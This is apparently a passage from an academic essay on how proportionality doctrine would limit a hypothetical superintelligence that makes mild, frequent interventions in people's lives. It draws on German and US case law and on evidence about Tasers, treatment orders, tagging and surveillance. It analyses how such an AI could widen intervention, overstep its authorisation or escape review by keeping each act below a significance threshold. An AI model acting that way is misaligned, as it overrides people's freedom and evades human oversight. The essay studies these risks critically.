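A simple model shows what happens if we do use a continuous scale. Suppose an intervention costs someone c in freedom and prevents a share e of a harm H, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Its expected benefit is p × e × H, so it passes when

p > c/(eH).

Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm (H) and an intervention would prevent it 90% of the time (e = 0.9). Locking someone's car for the night, with a burden of 90 units, is proportionate when the risk of an accident is above 90/900, or 10%. Delaying the engine, with a burden of 0.9, is proportionate when the risk is above 0.1%. The accident is equally harmful in both cases, but the risk needed to justify intervening is a hundred times lower. For drivers just above each threshold, the superintelligence would have to lock about 11 cars or delay about 1,100 drivers to prevent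 one accident.

German law on police surveillance works a little like this. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004), the police may bug a home only if specific facts point to a particularly serious crime. Tracking a car by satellite required only an initial suspicion of a crime of "considerable importance". The same court accepted this lower requirement partly because tracking can spare the suspect and other people a deeper intrusion, such as a microphone in the car (BVerfG, 2005).

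### Whether total restriction rises

A lower risk threshold means more interventions, but each of them costs less. Whether the total goes up depends on how many low-risk occasions there are. Suppose that the number of occasions with a risk above p is

N(p) = K × p^(−α),

where K is a constant and a larger α means that low-risk occasions are more common relative to high-risk ones. The superintelligence intervenes whenever the risk is above c/(eH), so total restriction is

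c × N(c/(eH)) = K × (eH)^α × c^(1 − α).

Lowering c, the burden of each intervention, reduces total restriction if α is less than 1 and increases it if α is more than 1. The table shows the effect of lowering c from 90 to 0.9, assuming 1,000 occasions with a risk above 10%.

| α | Interventions before | Interventions after | Total restriction before | Total restriction after | Additional harms prevented |
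|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 81 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 414 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 | 2,430 |

Making each intervention a hundred times less restrictive cuts the total restriction tenfold when α is 0.5 and raises it tenfold when α is 1.5. In this model, milder interventions are always more frequent, but they don't necessarily add up to more restriction overall. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Nobody has measured α for drunk driving or anything else a superintelligence might prevent. The best evidence may come from checking whether police and prisons intervened more often once they had milder tools.

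The gains and losses also fall on different people. In the last row, the 1,000 most dangerous people are much better off, because they lose ten minutes instead of their cars for the night. The other 999,000, nearly all of whom would have harmed nobody, are worse off because they used to be left alone.

Total restriction can't increase forever, because the number of occasions is finite. Suppose α is 1.5 and there are ten million occasions. Total restriction then peaks at about 1.9 million, when c is roughly 0.19. At that point the superintelligence intervenes on every occasion, so making each intervention milder only reduces the total. If c falls to 0.009, total restriction returns to the original 90,000, although there are 10,000 times as many interventions. Intervention could therefore become mild and constant, as conjectured, without making people less free on balance.

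### When small burdens combine

If burdens add up, it is hard to object to the total, because each intervention prevents more harm than it imposes in burden, and so all of them together do too. Even in the last row of the table, the superintelligence imposes 900,000 units of restriction to prevent far more than that in harm. An objection to the total therefore requires the combined burden to be greater than the sum of the individual burdens.

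The German doctrine of cumulative interference deals with such burdens, and its leading case is the 2005 decision on satellite tracking. Investigators suspected two members of an extremist group, the Anti-Imperialist Cell, of a series of bombings. They filmed the entrance to a house, tapped telephones, including one in a public phone box, and opened letters. The suspects evaded the officers following them, and found and disabled two tracking devices. In December 1995 the investigators hid a GPS receiver in the car. It recorded the car's speed and its position to within 50 metres, once a minute for about ten weeks.

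One of the men, sentenced to 13 years in prison for four attempted murders, complained that all these measures together interfered with his privacy so deeply that they needed a separate statute. The BVerfG rejected the complaint but agreed that "additive" interference carries a special danger. It held that all-round surveillance that could produce a comprehensive personality profile is unconstitutional, whatever the crime. To prevent this, the prosecutor in charge must know about every measure against a suspect, the files must record all of them, and prosecutors investigating the same person must know of each other.

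The judges thought the investigators had stayed within the limit. The receiver tracked the men only when they used the car, the other surveillance took place mainly at weekends, and the investigators did little eavesdropping. Jacoby, in *The Decision of the Bundesverfassungsgericht of April 12, 2005*, finds that this reasoning leaves all-round surveillance loosely defined. The judges gave more weight to eavesdropping than to filming, which suggests that the kind of measure matters more than how many are used.

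A superintelligence could easily meet the duty to keep records, since it would know about all its own measures. The ban on profiles would be much harder to comply with. To choose the mildest intervention, it would have to know what people are trying to do, and knowing that about everybody, every day, would require something very close to the comprehensive profile that the German court forbids. The doctrine could therefore rule out a very mild intervention because of the knowledge needed to choose it.

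American law reached a similar result in Carpenter v. United States (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter's phone at 12,898 points over 127 days. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Months of location records can reveal family, religious and sexual relationships that a single location usually would not. Chief Justice Roberts noted that police had rarely followed suspects for long periods because it was difficult and costly, whereas tracking a phone is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". The expense had protected people's privacy, and the warrant requirement partly replaced that protection.

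A warrant requires probable cause, which doesn't become easier to show when the search becomes cheaper. A superintelligence could follow a similar rule by keeping the risk threshold at 10% and using the milder means only above it. In the table, it would then make the same 1,000 interventions, each with a restriction of 0.9, and total restriction would fall from 90,000 to 900 whatever α is. But it would prevent none of the additional harms in the last column. When α is 1.5, it would let 2,430 serious harms happen to spare 999,000 people a short delay each. Many people would find that hard to accept if the delay were really all they suffered.

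### Keeping an overall account

In 2010 the German court ruled on a law that made telephone companies store everyone's connection data. It remarked that storing these data leaves "considerably less leeway" for other data collection without specific grounds. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel took up this idea and called for an overall account of surveillance, in which all existing powers would be reviewed together. A new power that looked harmless on its own might then be found to push the total beyond an acceptable level.

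The most serious attempt at such an account is the Surveillance Barometer, developed by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg. The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) reports that, in a study commissioned by the German government, the institute's researchers assessed more than 3,200 statutory powers and found most of them moderately severe. The institute launched a public online platform in May 2026. The Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* explains that the platform covers 5,256 powers and reflects the law at the end of 2025, but does not yet include severity scores.

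*How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* describes how the scoring works. Nine criteria determine how severe a power is. How private the information is counts for about a third of the score, while other criteria include the number of bystanders affected, the maximum duration and the degree of secrecy. Nine more criteria measure safeguards, such as the level of suspicion required and whether a judge must approve. Severity S and safeguards M each get a score of up to 10, and the final intensity is

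S − S × (0.15 × M/10).

A power with a severity of 6 and safeguards of 5 scores 5.55. Even perfect safeguards reduce severity by only 15%, because the researchers didn't want a secret search of someone's computer to score as low as a routine query just because it is subject to strict rules. German powers scored between about 3.1 and 7.3 in 2022.

This scoring is more systematic than what judges usually do. In the 2010 case, the majority called the storage of connection data "particularly serious", while a dissenting judge thought the interference was minor. On Alexy's scale these ratings are 4 and 1, a difference large enough to reverse the result in many cases. But the Barometer's weights come from the court's own case law, so they can make the court's judgements more consistent but don't show that those judgements are right.

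The researchers also want to know how often the authorities use each power, but they have very little data. According to heise online's *Monitoring*, the intelligence services gave them none, citing secrecy, and police computer systems usually don't record the legal basis for a measure. Some authorities still compile their annual figures by going through paper files. The available figures vary enormously. Airlines sent the federal police more than 424 million passenger records in 2022, while the police search computers remotely only a handful of times a year.

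To handle such differences, the Barometer would convert frequency into a score from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale and multiply it by intensity. This could hide the kind of accumulation of mild interventions that a superintelligence might cause. Suppose each tenfold increase in frequency adds one point, so that 1,000 interventions score 4 and 1,000,000 score 7. Suppose also that locking cars has an intensity of 8 and delaying engines an intensity of 1. Moving from a thousand locked cars to a million delayed engines would then reduce the score from 32 to 7, although total restriction in the table increased tenfold. The choice of scale therefore largely determines whether a shift to mild, frequent intervention counts as progress.

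### A budget for restriction

If restrictions can be added up, it should also be possible to limit their total. A superintelligence could have a yearly limit and be required to use it where it prevents the most harm. With α at 1.5, a limit equal to the original 90,000 would allow 100,000 delays. The superintelligence would use them on the riskiest occasions, which would raise the risk threshold from 0.1% without a limit to about 0.46%. It would prevent about 980 additional harms out of a possible 2,430.

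This amounts to multiplying the value of freedom by 4.6. If 0.9 was the whole burden of a delay, the budget makes everyone worse off on average, because it rules out interventions whose benefits exceed their burdens. The budget might still be sensible, because the combined burden may exceed the sum of the individual burdens, or because the superintelligence may have underestimated c. A tenfold underestimate would lower the risk threshold tenfold and, in the last row of the table, multiply the number of interventions by about 32.

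A budget measured in c doesn't help much with the second problem, since an agent that underestimates c tenfold will also think the budget allows ten times as many interventions. A limit on the number of interventions would be harder to get wrong, but it would favour harsh, lasting measures, because taking a man's car away for good would count as one intervention while delaying him every Friday would count as 52 a year.

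Each person could also have an individual budget of interventions, so that the burden doesn't keep falling on the same people. But if the woman used up hers by March, the superintelligence would have to let her drive drunk in April. Someone planning a murder could provoke a series of trivial interventions first, and then act freely.

It seems better to treat each further intervention against the same person as a greater burden than the last. Suppose the total burden of n interventions in a year is c × n², so that the nth adds c × (2n − 1). With c at 0.9, the first delay adds 0.9 and is justified once the risk reaches 0.1%. The fiftieth adds 89.1, almost as much as locking her car once, and is justified only once the risk reaches 9.9%. The superintelligence could still stop her from doing something very dangerous late in the year, but it could no longer meddle whenever she was slightly careless.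 The square is arbitrary, and somebody would have to work out how fast the burden of repeated small interventions really grows.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

Many critics of balancing think that some limits should hold however great the benefit is. The clearest legal example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on bugging homes, which held that everyone has a core of private life, including the expression of feelings, personal reflections and sexuality. No public interest can justify intruding on this core, so courts do not balance it against other interests. The police must stop listening when someone is alone or with close family, unless there are specific signs that the conversation will be about crimes. If they record something from the core by accident, they must delete it and may not use it.

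The weight formula has room for such limits. Alexy suggests treating them as principles with infinite abstract weight, so that even the slightest interference outweighs any finite benefit. A reason can also have an abstract weight of zero, so that it never counts. If protecting people from themselves were such a reason, the superintelligence could not use it to justify even an invisible drone for the climber without a rope. But Alexy opposes replacing proportionality with a guaranteed minimum, because judges would then have to uphold a serious interference with only weak reasons behind it, as long as the minimum remained intact. The German court avoids this by applying both, so a measure that stays out of the core must still be proportionate.

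An untouchable core would rule out some very mild interventions. A superintelligence would not be allowed to listen in everyone's bedroom for signs of violence, even if nobody noticed and it forgot everything else it heard. It also could not make much use of angry words spoken in private, because the court protects expressions of feeling that might reveal a motive, unless they refer to specific crimes. As with the smoke detector, waiting for clearer signs of danger could lead to fewer but harsher interventions. The core would not protect the woman's engine, which has nothing to do with her inner life.

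The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to weighing rights in general. He regards rights as a firewall, which collapses once judges treat them as goods to trade off against others. He also thinks judges have no rational standards for weighing, so they do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy replies that the *Titanic* judges gave understandable reasons for their ratings, and that anyone who disagrees can argue about what the constitution requires. He adds that the scale makes rights much stronger as interference becomes more severe. On the nine-step scale, imprisoning someone for life for throwing away a cigar stub would give a quotient of 256.

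That is a good answer for life imprisonment, but it doesn't help at the mild end, where the same doubling makes rights very weak. A theory that treats rights as barriers would give stronger protection there. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), holds that rights limit what others may do to a person, whatever good it would achieve. On this view, tampering with a harmless driver's car is wrong even if it delays him by only ten seconds. The barrier is lower for the woman who has had five drinks, since she has no right to endanger others. The theory would protect many of the 999,000 people in the table who pose little risk, although its defenders would have to say how much risk someone may impose before losing that protection. Giving the woman advice or steering other traffic away from her crosses no barrier around her, so both would still be allowed.

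The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis criticised balancing because it is presented as if it needed no moral reasoning. Alexy answers that balancing does need it, since calling the word "cripple" humiliating is a moral judgement, and the formula only shows where that judgement belongs. Kyritsis (2025), in *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality*, explains Tsakyrakis's second objection, which is that proportionality starts from "total freedom", a right to do anything one wants. That right initially includes even driving the wrong way up Lexington Avenue. Tsakyrakis thought rights should instead come from asking how people can live together with equal concern and respect, which leaves no right to endanger others.

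This second objection would make most mild interventions easier to justify. If the woman never had a right to drive drunk, stopping her takes nothing from her that needs weighing. But equal respect could rule out interventions that burden people very little. Suppose the average driver in one neighbourhood has a 0.12% risk of causing serious harm, and the average driver in another has a 0.08% risk. A superintelligence that intervened only above a 10% risk would need evidence about the individual driver, but with a threshold of 0.1% it could delay everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The delay might be trivial, but people could reasonably resent being treated as dangerous because of where they live.

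Other critics care mainly about who does the weighing. As Petersen describes their position, Grégoire Webber and others accept that somebody has to choose between conflicting values, but want an elected legislature to do it, not judges whom voters can't remove. Alexy can partly answer them, since he leaves the legislature free to decide when the values weigh equally. The objection is stronger against a superintelligence, which would both weigh the values and carry out the result. The objection would rule out even the mildest intervention that no legislature had authorised, but allow quite harsh ones that a legislature had approved.

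One way to combine the two positions is to give a superintelligence no discretion of its own, so that it needs the legislature's permission to act on a tie. Many of the mildest interventions would need that permission, because a light interference for a light benefit is a tie on the three-step scale. The legislature could set the level of risk above which the superintelligence may delay a car, since it could not vote on a million engine delays one by one.

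## What happened when institutions gained milder tools

Police forces, hospitals and courts have often gained milder tools, so we can check whether they then intervened more. In *The Punitive City* (1979), the sociologist Stanley Cohen argued that community programmes that reformers had promoted as alternatives to prison did not empty the prisons, and that they took in many people whom the authorities would previously have let go. Criminologists call this net-widening, because Cohen compared the justice system to a fishing net.

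Net-widening doesn't always increase total restriction. Suppose a prison cell counts as 10 units of restriction and an electronic tag as 1. If 100 people wear tags, of whom 20 would otherwise be in prison and 80 would be free, total restriction falls from 200 units to 100. It would rise only if fewer than one tag in ten replaced a cell. As in the model of many small burdens, the total depends on both how mild the new tool is and how often it replaces the old one.

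### Tasers in Chicago

A Taser fires two wired barbs and disables its target with an electric current, usually for five seconds. Police departments often buy Tasers hoping to shoot fewer people. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, studied Chicago, where at first only sergeants and training officers carried Tasers. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 to patrol officers. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. This method assumes that, without the new Tasers, use of force would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

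For the first two and a half years, Tasers mostly added to other kinds of force rather than replacing them. Patrol officers' total use of force rose by about 10% relative to the sergeants', although the increase was only marginally significant. Going by the estimates for each type of force, every 100 additional Taser incidents came with only about 45 fewer incidents involving other kinds of force.

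Ba and Grogger explain this with a model in which an officer picks the option with the best overall balance of time spent, risk of injury to herself and risk of discipline. She may therefore prefer a Taser to a gun, but she may also prefer it to talking to someone until he calms down. Researchers call the resulting overuse "lazy cop syndrome".

In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers. By then the manufacturer's course covered heart risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by 14% in the period after the retraining. It looks as if officers began to use Tasers instead of other force once they better understood the risks. The underlying figures, reported incidents per 100 officers per month, are less clear.

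| | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser incidents | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

Patrol officers ended up using force about as often as they had before they got Tasers. The estimated reduction comes from comparing them with sergeants, who used force more often over the same years, so it holds only if patrol officers' use of force would otherwise have risen similarly. Both groups also received the retraining, so the study can't isolate its effect.

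Tasers were supposed to replace guns above all. A later paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019), reports no decrease in firearm use. But firearm incidents are rare, and the earlier paper had only 733 from eleven years. Its estimate for the period after the retraining is compatible with anything from a fall of more than four-fifths to a rise of about a fifth.

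There is some evidence that officers use Tasers in place of guns. Ba and Grogger describe a training exercise in which two groups of 32 officers faced potentially lethal resistance. In the group without Tasers, 17 officers used their firearms, compared with 7 in the group that had them. The political scientists Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck studied changes in how strictly American appeals courts limit Taser use. Their abstract, in UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024), links these changes to more fatal police shootings. PoliSciData's *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings* specifies that the courts had become stricter. If the link is causal, limiting the milder tool led officers to use the harsher one more. Limiting a superintelligence's mild interventions could likewise lead it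 to use harsh ones more, if those were not also limited.

A Taser also may not be milder for the suspect than the tools it most often replaced. In Chicago, suspects were hurt in 36.9% of Taser incidents and 22.3% of incidents involving intermediate force such as pepper spray. Officers were hurt in 16.5% and 26% respectively, and this lower risk to officers may have been part of the Taser's appeal. The incidents may have differed in other ways, but civilian injuries did not fall significantly after patrol officers got Tasers, whereas police injuries fell significantly after the retraining.

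### A randomised trial in London

Most British police officers don't carry guns, so a Taser is harsher than most of the tools they already have. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, tested what happens when officers start to carry one. According to the University of Cambridge, they randomly chose 400 shifts of the City of London Police to include an officer with a Taser, and compared these with 400 shifts without one. The trial ran from June 2016 to June 2017 and covered 5,981 incidents.

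Officers who carried a Taser used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers, and colleagues who worked alongside them without one used force 19% more often. Yet officers drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice, so nearly all the additional force must have been something else, such as handcuffing and restraint. Ariel and colleagues attribute the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. They argue that suspects became more hostile and officers responded with more force.

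The evidence for the first half of that explanation is thin. There were six assaults on officers during Taser shifts and three during the others. If the nine assaults had fallen on the two kinds of shift at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time. PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* reports that the Police Federation, which represents officers, also objected that the City of London force is small and unusual. Complaints about the police fell from nine to five, though these numbers are small too.

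Although the trial took place during real police work, it provides little evidence about the effect of a tool's mildness. If force rose because suspects could see a weapon, officers could avoid the problem by hiding it, as Ariel and colleagues suggest. An engine that starts ten minutes late would not provoke anyone the way a visible weapon might.

National figures make it seem less likely that Taser use keeps growing on its own. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) show that recorded use doubled between the years ending in March 2018 and March 2021. The Home Office thinks this was probably because more officers had Tasers and forces kept better records. Use has since been stable, with 33,421 reports in the year to March 2025. Officers discharged the Taser in 8% of the cases where they recorded how they used it, and otherwise only drew it, aimed it or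 gave some other warning.

Rules can also limit use, as long as somebody defends them. Denver's police department let officers use Tasers in more circumstances for ten days in April 2026, then withdrew the change after the city's police watchdogs criticised it (Miami Herald, *Denver police reverse course on loosening Taser policy after watchdog cries foul*, 2026).

### Community treatment orders in England and Wales

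A community treatment order lets a psychiatric patient leave hospital on conditions, such as taking medication and attending appointments. Staff can't give the medication by force outside hospital, but the psychiatrist can recall the patient for up to 72 hours and then turn the recall into a full detention. England and Wales introduced these orders in November 2008, mainly for patients who kept stopping their treatment and returning to hospital.

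The Department of Health assumed that about 1,450 people would be on community treatment orders, roughly a tenth of the patients then in detention. Community Care reported that the King's Fund, a health think tank, expected more, possibly several thousand. *Community treatment orders in England*, a later review of national data, found about 4,500 new orders a year and about 5,400 people on orders at any one time. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* gives 6,575 new orders for that year, but warns of problems with the data.

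Hospital detentions also rose during the orders' first five years. The orders may still have replaced some detentions, because the total might have risen even more without them. Finding out required comparing similar patients with and without an order.

Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, compared two forms of compulsory supervision in 333 patients who were about to leave hospital. The law did not let the researchers assign anyone to purely voluntary care, so they assigned half of the patients to a community treatment order and half to an older form of leave, which psychiatrists use for short trial periods before ending compulsion. The first spell of compulsory supervision outside hospital lasted a median of 183 days in the group assigned to an order and 8 days in the group assigned to leave. Both groups saw their clinical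 teams equally often.

Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. The groups had similar symptoms, and the number of nights they spent in hospital did not differ to a statistically significant degree (a median of 41.5 with an order and 48 with leave). But patients assigned to an order spent a median of 255 days of that year under compulsion, compared with 102 for those given leave.

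In this trial, a less restrictive option seems to have worked as well, so a long order would fail even the strict necessity test. The extra months of compulsion mostly replaced time when the patient would have been free to refuse treatment, and little or no time in hospital. Living at home under an order is much less restrictive than living on a locked ward, but if it doesn't shorten patients' stays on the ward, it only adds to the total restriction on them.

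The trial isn't conclusive. Given its margin of error, the orders could have reduced readmissions by a quarter or increased them by a third. Burns and Molodynski (2014), in *Community treatment orders*, acknowledge that more than 20% of the patients did not get their assigned treatment. Without those patients, the readmission rates were 35% with an order and 39% with leave, still not a significant difference, although the patients with orders had shorter hospital stays. Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argues that the trial studied the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably didn't use the orders assertively.

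Psychiatrists did use the powers. Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016) followed 198 patients in *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* and found that 40% had been recalled to hospital. But Curtis may be right that the orders help some patients. *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders*, a 2026 study from New South Wales, compared 5,506 patients on orders with 9,761 similar patients. The orders made no significant difference to readmission overall, and the patients on them spent more days in hospital. However, among patients with psychoses such as schizophrenia, the odds of readmission were a third lower for those on orders. This is hard to reconcile with the English trial, in which most patients had schizophrenia. The results may differ because the Australian study didn't assign patients at random.

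Burns and Molodynski wanted psychiatrists to stop issuing new orders outside research until there was convincing evidence that they worked. They were dismayed that many consultants had refused to enter more patients into the trial because they "had seen with their own eyes" that the orders worked. About 64% of patients stayed out of hospital for the year on either regime, so a psychiatrist who put everyone on an order would see most of them do well and could easily credit the orders.

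The Mental Health Act 2025 keeps community treatment orders but narrows them. An order must now be based on a risk of serious harm, and the psychiatrist must consider how likely and how soon that harm is. A clinician who will look after the patient in the community must also be involved in the decision. The old law required an order's conditions to be "necessary or appropriate". The new Act deletes "or appropriate", which moves the conditions closer to a necessity test. The government expected to take about ten years to bring the whole Act into force.

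### Electronic tags

In *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013), the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied a case where a milder tool did replace a harsher one. In the province of Buenos Aires, judges could keep accused people in prison or send them home with an electronic tag. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more willing to use tags than others, so similar people were treated differently. About 22% of those released from prison were later rearrested, compared with 13% of those who had worn a tag.

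These people would otherwise have been in jail, and tagging them also seems to have protected the public better than jail would have. The scarcity of tags and the bad prison conditions probably helped, because a judge who disliked sending people to those prisons had good reason to save the tags for defendants who would otherwise go there. If tags had been unlimited, the same judge might also have tagged defendants who would otherwise have gone home without one.

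England and Wales, by contrast, have used tags to add restrictions. In April 2021 the government began fitting satellite tags to burglars, robbers and thieves as they left prison after sentences of at least a year. The scheme started in six police areas and expanded to nineteen that September. People wear the tag for up to twelve months, and the police can check whether they were near a reported burglary. They would have left prison on the same day without the tag, so it doesn't replace any time in a cell. It might still reduce restriction later if it deters crimes that would send them back to prison.

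Both uses could be defensible. Cohen warns about what alternatives to prison tend to become, but the Argentine case shows that this outcome is avoidable. The result seems to depend on which people officials choose to tag, and the technology does not determine that choice.

### The falling price of following someone

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the privacy researchers Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated what American police paid to follow a suspect. A team of five officers in cars cost $275 an hour. A GPS device on the suspect's car cost about $10 an hour over one day and $0.36 an hour over 28 days. Getting a phone's location from its network could cost as little as $0.04 an hour over 28 days, depending on the phone company.

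With $100,000, a police department could have officers follow one person round the clock for about 15 days. The same money would pay for GPS tracking of more than 400 people for 28 days each. Bankston and Soltani suggest, as a rule of thumb for courts, that a new technique probably violates people's expectations of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the old one. Almost everything a superintelligence did would fail this test, so the rule would not help much in choosing between its options.

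Later figures suggest that police conduct more surveillance when it becomes cheaper. A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google reported receiving 982 of these warrants in the United States in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Few of them can have replaced a team of officers in cars, because the police usually didn't yet know whom to follow. The warrants also covered bystanders, whom no one would have paid five officers to watch. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move people's location histories onto their own phones, which would leave it with much less location data to hand over.

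### Whether the cause was mildness

A new tool can be milder for the person it is used on or cheaper for the official who uses it, and these are easy to confuse. GPS tracking is a fairly clear case of a cheaper tool. A suspect is not obviously freer because a device follows him instead of five cars, and he may be less free, since the device never loses him in traffic. So if tracking became more common because it was cheap, that is little evidence of how a superintelligence would use mild tools.

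Community treatment orders are better evidence that mildness itself matters, because they were not especially convenient. A psychiatrist needed the agreement of a second professional, usually a social worker, and several days passed between the decision and the start of an order. Burns and colleagues say the process was deliberately slow so that nobody would use it for clinical convenience. Psychiatrists still used the orders far more than the government had expected. They may have found it easier to justify several months of supervision at home than several more months on a ward.

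But psychiatrists may also have used orders to avoid blame. If a patient harms somebody after leaving hospital without an order, people will ask why there wasn't one, but probably nobody will ever know if a patient spends a year on an order for no reason. A benevolent superintelligence would have no career to protect, and unlike a Chicago patrol officer it wouldn't need to worry about getting hurt. It might still acquire the psychiatrist's motive if the people who built it judged it by the harms it failed to prevent and did not count its unnecessary interventions.

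A superintelligence could also avoid the psychiatrists' mistake of relying on having seen their interventions work. It could leave some people alone at random and check whether they did any worse, as Burns and colleagues did. This would be hard to accept for serious harms, since some people in the comparison group might die. It seems more reasonable for interventions near the threshold of risk, which are also the most likely to be unnecessary.

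In other ways, human institutions are more restrained than a superintelligence would be. Police departments run out of officers and Argentine judges ran out of tags, so they had to save them for the cases that mattered most. A superintelligence might have no such shortages. Even without any of the bad incentives, it would have a good reason to intervene more often as its means became milder, because a smaller burden justifies acting on a smaller risk. We can't infer from the human cases how much more often, because costs, rules and incentives changed along with the tools, and none of these studies measured how many low-risk occasions there were.

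They do suggest that keeping the old risk threshold, so that a superintelligence uses mild means only on people who qualify for harsh ones, is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Community treatment orders already had such a rule, since only patients who had been detained in hospital could be put on one. Yet the patients in the trial were about to leave hospital anyway, and the order kept them under compulsion for months afterwards. To make sure that a mild means replaces a harsh one, the superintelligence would have to keep checking whether the harsh one would be justified at that moment. If locking the woman's car would have been justified on the night she had five drinks, the superintelligence may delay her engine that night, but not every night until the spring.

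## Interventions that nobody notices

The necessity test and the final weighing apply only to acts that count as interference. If an act limits somebody's freedom too slightly to count, nobody has to justify it, and no court asks whether a milder means existed. A superintelligence whose interventions all stayed below this threshold would face no tests.

Some courts have an explicit threshold of this kind. Since 2010 the European Court of Human Rights has been able to turn away people who suffered no "significant disadvantage", unless respect for human rights requires it to examine their case. It would probably turn away someone whose engine started ten minutes late. Human courts need such a rule so they don't have to handle too many trivial complaints, but an agent that makes a million small interventions could use it to escape review. In the earlier model, locking a car for the night took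 away 90 units of freedom and delaying an engine took away 0.9. If losses below 1 unit don't count, the superintelligence could replace one locked car with a hundred delays and never have to justify any of them.

### Scanning number plates

Cameras beside some German roads read the number plates of passing cars, and a computer compares them with police lists. If a plate isn't on a list, the system deletes the record at once, and the driver notices nothing. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both ways on whether such a check interferes with the driver's freedom.

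The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) explains the first decision. The judges saw no interference with drivers whose plates didn't match, provided the comparison was prompt, the data stayed anonymous, and both the law and the technology guaranteed immediate deletion without a trace. They still struck down the two state laws because these didn't specify what the police could use the scans for and would even have allowed them to track particular cars.

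This threshold soon kept the Federal Administrative Court from examining whether another law was constitutional. A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria had asked the courts to stop the Bavarian police from using that law to scan his license plates. The court saw no interference with him, even if the computer misread his plate and an officer looked at the picture before deleting it.

In December 2018 the Constitutional Court changed its mind. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) sets out the new reasoning, which has four main steps:

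1. A number plate is personal data, because the police can use it to find the car's owner. It makes no difference that everybody on the road can see it.
2. Collecting personal data is no interference if the authorities pick it up unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and delete it without having had any interest in it.
3. But the police do have an interest in the plates that don't match. They mean to check every passing car, and they couldn't find the wanted ones otherwise.
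4. The check limits a driver's freedom even if nothing follows from it. She may drive on only because the police have nothing on her, and people in a free society shouldn't have to prove that they are law-abiding in order to move around.

So the police had to justify the scans. The judges readily accepted that scanning was suitable and necessary, but rated it an interference of "considerable weight". They counted in the police's favour that plates are public, that the computer deletes them within seconds, and that most drivers suffer no consequences. They counted against the police that the scans were covert and included people who had given no cause for suspicion. The judges refused to treat the drivers' ignorance as mitigating, because drivers who don't notice a police check are spared the inconvenience but are still checked.

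The police now generally need a specific reason to scan, and a court must be able to review it. The scans must protect something of considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property, and the police are not allowed to scan everywhere. Bavaria's law failed partly because it did not require the police to record their reasons.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. The judges also mentioned the feeling of being constantly under surveillance, which drivers can have because the police law is public. Nobody would have that feeling about a superintelligence that hid completely. But each person could still carry on only if the check came out in her favour, so most of the argument seems to hold even if the superintelligence is perfectly hidden.

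The judges distinguished the scans from speed cameras, which measure every car but identify only the ones that are speeding, so a driver who keeps to the limit suffers no interference. The police may also stop cars at random for road safety, because checks on risky activities need no specific reason. A superintelligence that compared everybody with a list of people it thought dangerous would be interfering with everybody. A device in the car that stayed silent until the driving became dangerous would be much closer to a speed camera. The ruling therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to look for dangerous acts instead of dangerous people, even though signs of a dangerous act tend to appear late.

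### Searches that find only what is illegal

American judges have paid more attention to what a search reveals than to who undergoes it. In the US Supreme Court case *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper had stopped a driver for speeding, and nobody suspected him of anything else. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a drug dog around the car. The dog reacted at the boot, where the officers found marijuana, and the driver received a 12-year prison sentence.

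The justices held by six votes to two that the officers needed no suspicion to use the dog. They reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping illegal drugs private, so a sniff that reveals only them affects no legitimate interest. They contrasted this with a 2001 case in which police had pointed a heat sensor at a house to find marijuana lamps. That was a search, because the sensor could also show when somebody was taking a bath.

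Taken broadly, this reasoning would let a superintelligence check everyone all the time, as long as each check revealed only illegal conduct. But the exemption might not cover much of what a superintelligence would want to know. Having five drinks is legal, and so is thinking about driving home. Only driving, or in some places sitting at the wheel ready to drive, would be an offence it could look for without learning about lawful behaviour. A superintelligence that wanted to act early and gently would nearly always have to look at lawful behaviour.

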